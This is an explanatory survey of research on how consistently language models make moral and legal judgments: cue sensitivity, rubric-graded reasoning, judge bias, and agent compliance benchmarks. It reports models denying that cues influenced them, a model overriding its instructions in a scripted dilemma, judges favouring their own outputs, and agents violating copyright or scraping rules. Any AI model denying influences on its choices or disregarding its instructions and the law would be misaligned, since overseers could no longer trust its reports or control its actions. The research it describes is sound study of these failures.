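Across all three moods, the shifts in ambiguous cases ranged from 10 to 21 percentage points. A shift of this size does not always change the verdict, since a model that goes from 75% to 60% still favours the same action. In clear cases, only the small Llama model shifted much. Three of the four models are very small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

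Adding a story often mattered more than the story's mood. In ambiguous cases, neutral stories changed the answers almost as much as unpleasant ones. In clear cases, Llama gave the right action an average probability of 96% with no story, 75% after a neutral one and 66% after an unpleasant one. About 21 points of the 30-point drop came from adding any story.

GPT-4.1 was steady in the clear MoralChoice cases but less so when it had to judge other people's behaviour. On 500 situations from Norm Bank, it gave "It's wrong" an average probability of 55% with no story beforehand, 61% after a neutral story and 87% after an unpleasant one.

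The wording of the MoralChoice question, "Which of the following would you do?", may explain some of the changes in the answers. The stories also addressed the reader as "you". When the researchers let Qwen reason before answering, its reasoning in one case included the possibility that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate had put the user in a bad mood. Mood is relevant to predicting what someone will do, but not to judging what they should do. Reasoning did not make Qwen's answers noticeably more consistent, and telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help either.

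### Cues that push in both directions

An irrelevant story does not favour either answer, but many real prompts do, because users say what they hope to hear or mention what other people think. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested such cues in matched pairs in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. In their main task, a model chose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. It made each choice without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other.

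The seven kinds of cue included a user's preference, a survey result, an emotional appeal, and three worked examples in which the favoured group won. The researchers ran the same test on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday conflicts between values. They used five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Task | Average shift from a cue | Average shift from repeating the test without a cue | Significant effects that went against the cue |
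|---|---|---|---|
| Saving lives | 15.0 points | 1.1 points | 17.7% |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points | 0.2% |

The third column shows that little of the movement is random variation. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose one answer 47% of the time without a cue. Adding one sentence about what "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on the direction of the cue.

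Testing cues in both directions matters, but pooling the results can hide opposite effects. Suppose a model saves the young in 50% of trials without a cue, 80% when the cue favours the young, and 20% when it favours the old. Pooling the trials with cues would give an average of 50%, as if the cues did nothing. Testing only the cue for the young would reveal a 30-point shift, but not whether the model follows any cue or is just easily persuaded to favour the young. A model of the second kind might also go from 50% to 80% with that cue but stay at 50% when the cue favours the old.

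Hidden differences of this kind turned out to be common. In the first two tasks, Blandfort and colleagues looked at the conditions where a model had no detectable preference without a cue. In about 40% of them, it was significantly easier to push one way than the other. (After a correction for the large number of tests, the figures were 43% for saving lives and 29% for BBQ.)

Testing a cue in only one direction can be misleading, as a small pilot study shows. GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off, had to decide which patients a hospital should treat first after a disaster. One group had arrived by private ambulance from a residential community, the other on foot from a bus station. Without a cue, the model put the bus-station patients first in 47% of runs. That figure rose to 81% when the prompt said that the chief of emergency medicine preferred to treat them first, and to 88% when it said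 that the chief preferred to treat the ambulance patients first. The first increase alone would have looked like deference to authority. Perhaps any mention of favouring one group led the model to give more weight to the poorer one.

Reasoning changed how much each cue affected the models' answers. In the life-saving task, it weakened the effects of users' preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by about 65% on average, while on BBQ it weakened them slightly or hardly at all. In both tasks, it more than tripled the effect of the worked examples. In their written reasoning, models tended to reject social pressure on principle but to treat the examples as clues to a hidden rule. After seeing examples that favoured right-handed people, Grok looked for a reason why right-handed people might be worth more.

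The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, after they had chosen, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of the trials where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. This figure mostly reflects GPT-5.2, since DeepSeek had few such trials and admitted the influence in 92% of them. Some of the denials may also be true. If a cue raises the rate of a choice from 50% to 65%, most of those choices could have happened without it, and we can't tell from a single trial whether the cue changed the choice.

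### Fifteen models on the meaning of insurance terms

American judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking what its words mean to ordinary speakers of English. In a case about whether "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots and suggested that their vast training data could make them useful for this. Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested the idea in *Prompting from the bench* (2025), using 138 short insurance disputes that more than 1,300 people had already judged.

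One study put each insurance dispute to 15 models in nine forms. The simplest was a yes-or-no question about whether the policyholder was covered. Others reversed the order of "yes" and "no", replaced "covered" with "not covered", had the model agree or disagree with a statement, or offered options A and B. The facts and the words being interpreted were the same in all nine forms. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute produced the same judgment every time.

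That result makes the better models look less consistent than they are. GPT-4 gave the same judgment on all nine forms for only five of the 138 disputes, but it did so on at least seven forms for 125 of them. One form asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the person was not covered, which is confusing for people too. The human participants didn't see all nine forms, so it isn't clear how consistent they would have been.

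Some models' answers barely depended on the dispute. When asked the simplest question, six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three gave it to all 138. Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to stopped clocks. A model that always answered "covered" would still agree with the human majority on 61% of the disputes.

The reversed questions help expose such models. A model that always says "yes", and always picks the same letter when it has options, judges the person covered on five of the nine forms and not covered on the other four. The smallest Llama model trained to follow instructions split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, as this habit would produce. If "yes" had meant "covered" on all nine forms, the same habit would have looked like perfect consistency.

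Agreement with people was moderate at best. The highest R² in the study was 0.60, meaning that GPT-4's probabilities on the simplest question accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people judged each policyholder to be covered. With the best possible cut-off, these probabilities predicted the majority's answer 83% of the time.

Most of these models had little training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions, so they are a poor guide to current systems. In a follow-up study cited by Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly stable across question forms but still did not match people's judgments well. Judged on stability alone, it would have seemed more suitable for the task than it was.

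### Why stability is not enough

A program that answers "wrong" to every moral question passes any invariance test that keeps the meaning of "wrong" fixed. Its answer stays the same when an irrelevant story about cinnamon rolls is added, but also when the question changes from someone stealing wages to someone paying them in full. A test of judgment therefore also needs changes that ought to alter the answer.

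Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, include both kinds of change. Nine models acted as agents in three scripted dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak despite instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers reworded each dilemma in five ways, raised the stakes in five steps, and in some versions added facts that settled what to do. They then scored four properties from 0 to 1:

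- stability: the model acts the same way when only the wording changes;
- monotonicity: as the stakes rise, its behaviour moves in one direction or stays put;
- decisiveness: its choices are not close to a coin toss;
- viability: once the added facts make one option better for everyone and clearly permitted, it takes that option.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores. An agent that always acts gets 1 on the first three, but it is right in only half of the settled versions, so it gets 0 for viability and 0 overall.

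Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to this kind of rigidity in a dilemma about a financial service. A customer asked about data policies, and the agent's instructions were to link to the online policy rather than explain it. Claude explained the details almost every time. In some trials it did so even after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the online version. Its viability score was 0.43, meaning it was right in about 72% of the settled versions. Yet its overall score was 0.81, the best of any model in that dilemma, because its other three scores were nearly perfect. Libert and colleagues warn that training models to raise the overall score could push them towards rigid rule-following.

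Elsewhere, however, rewording alone changed how often eight of the nine models took an action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one dilemma. The largest change was 99 points. These are each model's worst results and may exaggerate the instability. If a model switches abruptly from acting to not acting as the stakes rise, a paraphrase that moves the switch by one level of stakes can completely change the model's behaviour at that level and no other.

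A legal experiment had already combined the two kinds of change. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that an earlier study had given to 31 US federal judges. The defendant was either remorseful or openly scornful of the tribunal, which was supposed to make no difference. The precedent supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it, which was supposed to matter. These are the results when it supported upholding:

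| Who decided | Upheld, remorseful defendant | Upheld, scornful defendant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |
| Federal judges | 40% | 100% |

GPT-4o upheld significantly fewer convictions when the precedent favored reversal, so its consistency across defendants did not come from upholding every conviction. The judges' decisions depended on the defendant but not significantly on the precedent, though each of the four conditions had only about eight judges. Law students behaved more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

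The model had an easier task than the judges in one respect. The precedent and the trial judgment were too long for it, so it worked from its own summaries, while the judges had the full documents. A summary may have made the point of the precedent hard to miss.

### Training a model to be consistent

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found that a model can become more consistent without judging any better. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the arguments the model preferred. The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would improve its moral judgment.

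They compared the trained model with the original, and also with the original after it had seen four worked examples chosen to encourage good answers:

| Measure | Original | Trained | Original with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places, in ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
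| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Picked the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

Training made the model more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but also more likely to accept the user's framing. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the most convenient premise, which is usually the one in the prompt. The worked examples fit this explanation, since they produced the steadiest verdicts and by far the most acceptance of users' framing. But they also made the model less likely to side with the storyteller, so it did not become more pliable in every way.

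A model that sides with whoever tells the story is also inconsistent, because its verdict on a conflict changes when the other party describes it. The study therefore shows, in part, that a model can become consistent in one way without becoming consistent in another. Even its consistency about order did not carry over to a different task. When the model had to choose the better of two arguments written by people, swapping their order changed its choice in 38.5% of cases after training, up from 29.9% before.

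Only the fables had a correct answer, and finding the moral of a fable tests reading comprehension as well as moral judgment. The three-point loss is also modest and comes from a single small model, trained only once in each configuration. This is enough to show that consistency and accuracy can diverge, but not how often they do in larger models.

### When a cue is a reason

Invariance tests depend on knowing that a change is irrelevant, but some changes matter. Suppose someone tells Dana, "I'd rather you didn't report this." The request gives her little reason to keep quiet if it comes from Mark, but she should take it seriously if it comes from Samir, because the stolen wages were his. A model that ignored the request in both cases would be consistent but would overlook the victim's wishes.

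The same goes for several cues in the direction-flipped audit. A user's preference is a good reason to recommend one of two equally worthy charities, but not to let one stranger die instead of another. A survey is evidence of what most people think, which is what a model has to predict on a benchmark with crowdsourced labels, even though it does not show that an act is right. Worked examples are a normal way to tell a model what a task requires, so a model that looks for the rule behind them may be doing what its user wants, though it should still refuse to infer that right-handed people's lives are worth more.

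Uneven responses to pressure can also be desirable. On BBQ questions about negative traits, models chose the poorer person 68% of the time, and they were much easier to push away from this stereotype than further towards it. Blandfort and colleagues note that such a model may be preferable to one that is equally easy to push in both directions.

It is harder to tell whether a change of narrator should affect a verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the point of view of posts from "Am I the Asshole?" flipped 21% to 27% of models' verdicts, while cues pushing towards a verdict flipped 9% to 12%. If the facts are certain, it should not matter who tells them, but a careful reader might trust a participant's one-sided account less than a bystander's.

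Remorse raises the same question in law. Posner and Saran concede that a judge could treat a defendant's remorse as evidence of intent, which would make it relevant to guilt. Some of the judges' apparent bias might then have been legal reasoning.

Researchers can avoid these disputes by changing only things that nobody would defend as reasons, such as the order of the options. But this restricts the test to the least interesting influences, and the small Gemma model learned to resist the effect of option order without getting better at moral judgment. To test more contentious cues, researchers have to say in advance why the cue should not count and which question the model is supposed to answer.

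## Grading the reasons a model gives

A model can match a benchmark's label by accident, or give the same verdict under every rewording for a poor reason. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) imagine two models judging whether a doctor should break a patient's confidence to prevent harm. One weighs the consequences at every step. The other considers the duty of confidentiality, then good character, then costs and benefits. Both approve of the disclosure, so a test that records only verdicts gives them the same mark.

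Grading the reasons also helps when people can't agree on a label. Two sensible people may disagree about whether Dana should report Mark, yet agree that a good answer has to mention Samir's lost wages. Several newer benchmarks therefore grade the reasoning a model writes before giving its verdict.

### How rubric grading works

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a written answer. *MoReBench* (2025) has 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria, about 23 per dilemma. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, wrote the criteria, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. Every criterion has a weight, from +3 for a point that a good answer must include to −3 for a serious fault. A model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, then marks each criterion as met or not met.

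An answer earns a criterion's weight by meeting a positive criterion or by avoiding a negative one. The score is the weight earned divided by the total weight, ignoring minus signs. Here is a made-up rubric of three criteria for Dana's case, with the marks for one answer:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's reply | Weight earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that Samir has lost pay he worked for | +3 | Yes | 3 |
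| Considers that Mark may record overtime on another sheet | +2 | No | 0 |
| Advises Dana to alter the timesheet secretly | −3 | No | 3 |

The score is (3 + 0 + 3) / (3 + 2 + 3), or 75%. A blank page would get 3/8, or 37.5%, because it contains no bad advice. Negative criteria carry about a tenth of the weight in *MoReBench*, so a blank page would score about 10% there.

### What the moral rubrics found

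*MoReBench* mainly grades thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer. Across 14 models, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice. On the other four kinds of criteria, the averages were between 48% and 54%. The lowest was for explaining how the different considerations fit together. (These averages come from the paper's table, and its text gives lower figures for some of them.)

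The paper attributes the high score for harmlessness to developers' emphasis on preventing harm. The scoring rule may also contribute. In the paper's sample rubric, both harmlessness criteria describe something an answer should not say, so an empty answer would satisfy them.

A model can earn credit on the same rubric by repeating the question. The case concerns a climbing expedition whose leader must decide whether to press on for the sake of medical research, although one climber shows signs of altitude sickness. It states that turning back would endanger the team's grant funding and reputations, and that the team's physiologist wants to continue. The rubric gives credit for mentioning each of these points. As in most moral vignettes, the author has already picked out the relevant considerations, so the model does not have to identify them itself.

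Ranking models by their traces also requires caution, because developers of open models publish the full trace, while the large commercial developers usually show only a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces met 32% of the criteria about identifying relevant considerations, compared with 69% for a much smaller Qwen model. But *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used the same rubrics and judge to score the ordinary answers of 13 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. It probably scored poorly in the original study because Google reveals so little of its reasoning.

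Response length also affects scores. *MoReBench* compared models of different sizes in five families, and the largest model did not score highest in any of them, perhaps because smaller models write out more of their steps and so meet more criteria. The paper also reports a length-corrected score, which multiplies a model's score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its responses in characters. The largest model led in four of the five families on this measure. But the correction is so severe that a model that scores 40 with an average of 500 characters ends up with 80, while one that scores 70 with an average of 2,000 characters ends up with 35.

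### Are the rubrics too demanding?

Zhu and Lazar argue that the benchmark underrates models because it compares two different tasks. The experts listed everything that a good analysis might mention, whereas the models wrote ordinary answers, which seldom cover everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore had seven models write rubrics of their own for 100 of the dilemmas. The same model judge then decided whether each human criterion made the same point as something in the model's rubric. Both columns below are weighted percentages:

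| Model | Human criteria that its rubric covered | Score of its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The three frontier models know of most of the considerations the experts listed, so their lower scores on ordinary answers don't show ignorance. But the four small models did almost as well, and Llama 3.1 8B covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the two groups are at least 9.8 points apart on ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. Listing considerations may also be easy. The prompt required at least 20 criteria, and a long list of stock points, such as effects on trust or the need to justify the conclusion, will match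 something in almost any expert's rubric.

As a control, the judge could compare each human rubric with one that a model wrote for a different dilemma, which would help to decide between these explanations. If a rubric about a music journalist covered 60% of the criteria about the climbers, most of the 89% would reflect generic points. The paper also reports lower coverage on a cruder measure, text similarity, by which 46.5% of the distinct points in the human rubrics had no close match in the models' rubrics. However, such measures often miss points that have the same meaning but different wording.

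On 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar found 2.26 times as many points that appeared only in a model's rubric as points that appeared only in the experts'. Length explains part of the difference, since GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma and the experts wrote about 23. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. Only the experts pointed out that another journalist might write the article anyway, or that the rest of the band might be blameless.

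The other part of the reply concerns how the experts worded their criteria. *MoReBench* told them to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against that rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes. Together they rewrote 5,043 criteria, or 44%. The average score of the 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

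Some of the original criteria were too narrow. One required an answer to explain that refusing medication leaves a therapist with no clear way forward. The new version requires the answer to address the practical implications of declining medication, including the effect on treatment options. But a broader criterion is also easier to meet, so scores were bound to rise. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test barely distinguishes them. The experts had also been instructed to make each criterion highly specific to the case, but the rewriting enforced only the rule about generality.

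The 44% figure comes from GPT-5.4, the strictest of three models that Zhu and Lazar tried as checkers. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, all three checkers rejected 23.8% of the human criteria and 5.8% of the model-written ones. The complaint is therefore valid, but it may apply to closer to a quarter of the human criteria than half. No human expert took part in this comparison.

*MoReBench* already includes essays that would provide a better test of the new wording. Its experts wrote deliberately weak, middling and strong essays on 30 dilemmas, and the three levels received different scores under the original rubrics. If they still did under the rewritten rubrics, the rewriting would have removed only unfair obstacles, but if weak essays also scored around 90, it would have removed most of the difficulty.

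Those essays also support the claim that the original scores look worse than they are. Zhu and Lazar remark that nobody knows what a person would score on the ordinary task. The strong essays averaged 0.53, and a second set of strong essays, arguing for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. The paper describes a scale from 0 to 100, but its formula can also give negative values, so the essays earned about 54% or about 77% of the available weight, depending on which scale applies. Either way, trained people writing 500 careful words fell well short of full marks, so a model that scores 70 has not obviously reasoned badly.

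An answer can still get full marks on a rubric if it lists every consideration and then recommends something that doesn't follow from them. Zhu and Lazar accept that the method cannot test whether a recommendation fits the argument. Their results are good evidence that models can name what matters in a clearly described dilemma, but much weaker evidence that models weigh those considerations well.

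### Do the stated reasons produce the answer?

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues looked for mismatches between models' moral language and their choices. They put six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, to 13 models and collected more than 600 responses. Language models then sorted the responses by Kohlberg's stages of moral development. About 86% fell into the two highest stages, which involve abstract principles such as human dignity. The paper puts the figure for human adults at roughly 20%.

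For most models, the reasons generally matched the choices. The association was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of lower stages. They call this mismatch "moral decoupling" and count it as evidence for a broader hypothesis, "moral ventriloquism", that training has taught models to sound morally mature without the underlying reasoning.

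However, a choice probably can't have a stage, because in Kohlberg's theory the stage belongs to the justification. A person at any stage may say that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't. Some of the mismatches may therefore come from the classification. The evidence for the classification is also thin. Three model judges gave similar average stages, from 5.35 to 5.47, but this doesn't show that they agreed about individual responses, and no people checked their ratings. Responses with denser and more complex wording tended to get higher stages, so the judges may have rewarded style.

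Even a perfect match would not show that the stated reasons drove the choice. A model could settle on an answer first and then write reasons to fit, and the text might look the same as if it had reasoned its way there. A genuine mismatch is more informative because it shows that the stated principle did not determine the choice. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a causal claim would require studying the models' internal workings.

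Another approach is to change the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. Huang and colleagues gave six OpenAI models 100 moral scenarios and varied how they had to reason. The models matched the label 60.8% of the time when they reasoned in steps and could draw on any ethical theory, but 53.4% when they had to keep to one theory. The required reasoning evidently affected the verdicts, although an instruction to think like a utilitarian could also change a verdict directly, regardless of the reasoning the model writes. A stricter test would alter one step of a model's own reasoning and let the model continue from there.

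Asking the model what influenced its answer is unreliable, since models sometimes deny that a cue influenced them when it probably did. A grader also can't assume that a good trace leads to a good answer. In *MoReBench*, the correlation between models' trace scores and answer scores was 0.21 before the length correction and 0.47 after it. With so few models, neither figure differs reliably from zero. A rubric score therefore can't establish moral competence, which requires that the right considerations produce the answer.

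### What a legal justification needs

A similar problem arises with legal prediction programs. Software can highlight the words that pushed a program towards its prediction. These highlights explain only the program's behaviour, though they look like an explanation of the verdict. Highlighting "claimant failed to" would accurately show why Watson and colleagues' program predicted a loss, but the phrase is not a reason for the claim to fail.

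Highlighting sensible words isn't enough either. In the warehouse worker's overtime claim, a program might highlight "agreed", "March" and "time and a half". The losing employer could not tell from this which rule it had broken, or what to dispute on appeal. A justification has to connect the facts to a rule. German law students learn to do this in four steps, which *BenGER* uses as the basis for its grading:

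1. State the rule that might apply: an employer must pay the wages due under the contract.
2. Define its elements: a spoken promise can be part of the contract if the person who made it had authority to do so.
3. Match each element to the facts: the manager promised time and a half in March and was in charge of pay.
4. Draw the conclusion: the employer owes the worker the money.

Highlighting can contribute at most some facts to the third step. Santosh and colleagues compared a network's most influential paragraphs with the experts' choices, but even perfect agreement would show only that the network had found the right facts, not that it had applied the right rule to them.

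### A German exam and its graders

*BenGER* contains 581 published exam cases, 15 new ones and 531 short questions. GPT-5.4-mini grades each exam answer using the case and a reference solution. It scores ten aspects, such as legal grounding and how well the answer matches rules to facts, for a total of up to 100 points, with 50 needed to pass. Unlike the moral rubrics, the aspects are the same for every case.

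GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 59 to 62 points on the published cases, passing 76% to 83% of the time, and 67 to 69 points on the new ones. People who worked on the new cases without AI, mostly law students with a two-hour limit, averaged 50, and those who could use AI averaged 66.

To check the judge, legally trained reviewers graded 45 answers to the new cases without knowing who or what had written them. Each answer got three such reviews. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' averages. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.60 for whether an answer should pass. The highest and lowest of the three reviewers' scores for an answer were 24 points apart on average. Disagreement like this seems to be normal for German legal grading. In an earlier experiment that *BenGER* describes,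 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams on an 18-point scale, and the highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by 6.5 points on average.

The judge agreed with the reviewers less on answers written by language models than it did overall, with the correlation falling to 0.64. In a test of how many of the five reviewers the judge could replace, it passed for three on human-written answers and for none on model-written ones. These counts are rough because there were so few reviewers and answers, but the weakness matters because a benchmark for language models needs a judge that is reliable on model-written answers.

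Two other legal benchmarks with rubrics report similar levels of agreement. In *LexRubric* (2026), a model judge agreed with three legal experts on 79% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.59. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) found that strong models grade reliably but more loosely than lawyers, because they mistake one legal concept for a similar one. A judge that makes this mistake could give credit for an answer that argues well from the wrong rule. *BenGER* reports that such answers were a typical failure of the open models it tested.

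### Biases of model judges

Some grading errors favour particular kinds of answer, so they don't average out over many items. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five models compare pairs of answers that were meant to be equally good, but in which one was longer or had more formatting, such as headings and bullet points. A score of 1 in the table means that the judge always preferred the longer or more formatted answer, −1 that it always preferred the other, and 0 that it had no overall preference:

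| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 |

Three model judges favoured longer answers, but every judge except Llama had a stronger preference for formatted ones. The preference for formatting doesn't seem to reflect a real gain in readability. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

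All five judges are now old, and Soumik tested whole answers side by side. Yes-or-no criteria depend less on a judge's taste, but length still matters because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion.

Judges may also favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes a given test. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed a failed criterion for its own outputs and for outputs from unrelated models. On programming tasks, GPT-5's rate was 20 times as high for its own outputs. This ratio exaggerates the problem, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly and probably made few such errors with other models' programs. On medical conversations, where the criteria require more judgment, GPT-5 overrated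 itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of five models.

GPT-OSS-120B, which graded the moral dilemmas, also favoured itself on programming but not on the medical conversations. When it graded answers to the dilemmas for Zhu and Lazar, it gave its own 70.2, slightly below the other models' average of 70.9, so self-preference probably did not distort those scores much.

A common remedy is to use judges from several companies and take a majority vote. Pombal and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference without eliminating it. A majority vote also can't correct an error that all the judges share. *BenGER* tried six judges from different companies. They ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, but all six were worse substitutes for human reviewers when the answers came from language models.

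## Tests of whether AI agents obey the law

Tests of compliance have to measure what a model does, because a model that can explain the law may still break it. Suppose the warehouse company connects a model to its payroll software and asks it to reduce the overtime bill by Friday. Developers call such a system an agent because it carries out tasks through other software instead of only producing text. To learn whether the agent would delete hours that Samir has worked, researchers have to give it the payroll software, or a convincing copy, and watch what it does.

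Tests of whether an AI agent obeys the law mostly check its tool calls, which are the commands it sends to other programs. A call might contain an employee's name, a date and a number of hours. The log of these calls records what the agent did, regardless of what it wrote about its reasons.

### Law-following AI

Interest in such tests comes partly from *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that in high-stakes settings, such as government, developers should design agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. A law-following agent is loyal to the people it works for within the limits of the law, so it refuses unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and fear that a government staffed by such agents would be more prone to tyranny than one staffed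 by people.

Earlier proposals for law-abiding machines usually had programmers translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think agents can work from the law as written, because models can already read statutes and search for changes in the law, and could consult a lawyer in hard cases. They also want the law to impose duties on agents directly, without giving them the rights of legal persons. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this their central innovation.

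In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before governments entrust AI agents with power, someone must verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it.

### Innocent requests under EU law

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) places agents in six imaginary organizations in the European Union, each covering one area of law: data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection or scientific misconduct. The users' requests are innocent, but the agent can carry out each one lawfully or unlawfully. To invent an example, a manager might ask the agent to send a newsletter to "all our contacts" with a mailing tool that has a setting to include or leave out people who have withdrawn their consent, and including them would be a violation.

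A program compares the settings in the agent's first reply with a list of unlawful values, backed by citations to EU law, and counts the trial as a violation if any setting matches. This avoids the biases of model judges, but it works only where the tool offers a fixed set of options. It would miss an unlawful promise in the text of an email, or a violation in a later step.

The seven models acted lawfully in 38% to 55% of the trials that counted. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best and Qwen3 14B worst. Lichkovski and colleagues describe the gap between them as 27.4 points, but in their results it is 17.2. Most of the ranking is uncertain, because the 600 requests are rewordings of only 60 originals. Allowing for that, each score has a margin of error of eight or nine points either way. The results also lack a baseline. If most settings have two values, a model that chose blindly would often act lawfully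 about half the time, so a score of 55% could reflect very little attention to the law.

To guard against contamination, the researchers published a preview of the test and kept the rest private.

### Choosing photographs

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, July 2026), a benchmark on American copyright law, provided a clearer baseline. Agents had to pick a picture for a company's web page, for T-shirts and caps, or for a presentation to investors. They chose from a folder of 100 photographs from the US National Park Service, which anyone may use, and 100 from a commercial stock library. The researchers matched the two sets for subject and visual quality and removed any pair with a visible watermark. An agent could reliably tell them apart only by opening a file's metadata, the attached information that includes a copyright notice. Choosing a stock photograph counted as a violation.

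The agents worked under four versions of the request: a plain one, one with a reminder to respect copyright, one in a hurry, and one in a hurry that also told them not to worry about licences. Here are violation rates for five of the 11 models and for people without legal training, averaged over the three tasks:

| Who chose | Plain request | Reminder of copyright | Hurried | Told not to worry about licences |
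|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 10% | 42% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45% | 19% | 48% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

Half of the pictures were stock photographs, so an agent that picked one without checking would commit a violation about 50% of the time. With the plain request, Llama 4 Scout committed violations at that rate, and the best models did somewhat better. Carelessness explains most of this result better than Hui and colleagues' conclusion that agents often put the task before the law. The lawful pictures were just as good and equally available, so the agents gained nothing by breaking the law. When the researchers read the records of 100 violations, the agent had never opened the metadata in about 45 and had knowingly put the user's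 wishes first in only about 10.

(Carelessness is still a legal problem, since American copyright law holds people liable even if they did not know that a work was protected.)

People did better than every model after the reminder, but only 176 people took part, spread over 12 combinations of task and request. With about 15 people per combination, one person's choice changes that combination's result by almost seven percentage points. People's lead over Gemini 3 Pro could therefore be partly luck, though their lead over the weaker models is convincing.

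### Scraping websites that forbid it

An agent that breaks no rules may be refusing to do anything. *SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) checked for this in November 2026 by including tasks that the agent was free to carry out. It instructed agents to scrape (automatically collect content from) the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites. Of these sites, 1,626 prohibited scraping, either in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated visitors should avoid. The other 269 had no explicit prohibition. Fetching any content page from a site that prohibited scraping counted as a violation, but reading its terms or robots.txt file did not.

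With the plain instruction to scrape the page, five of the six models almost never held back, and Grok 4.20 did so on 11% of the prohibited sites. Models became much more compliant when the prompt included the full text of the site's policies. The most telling comparison is between sites with and without a prohibition, because an agent that follows the policies should refuse only where there is one:

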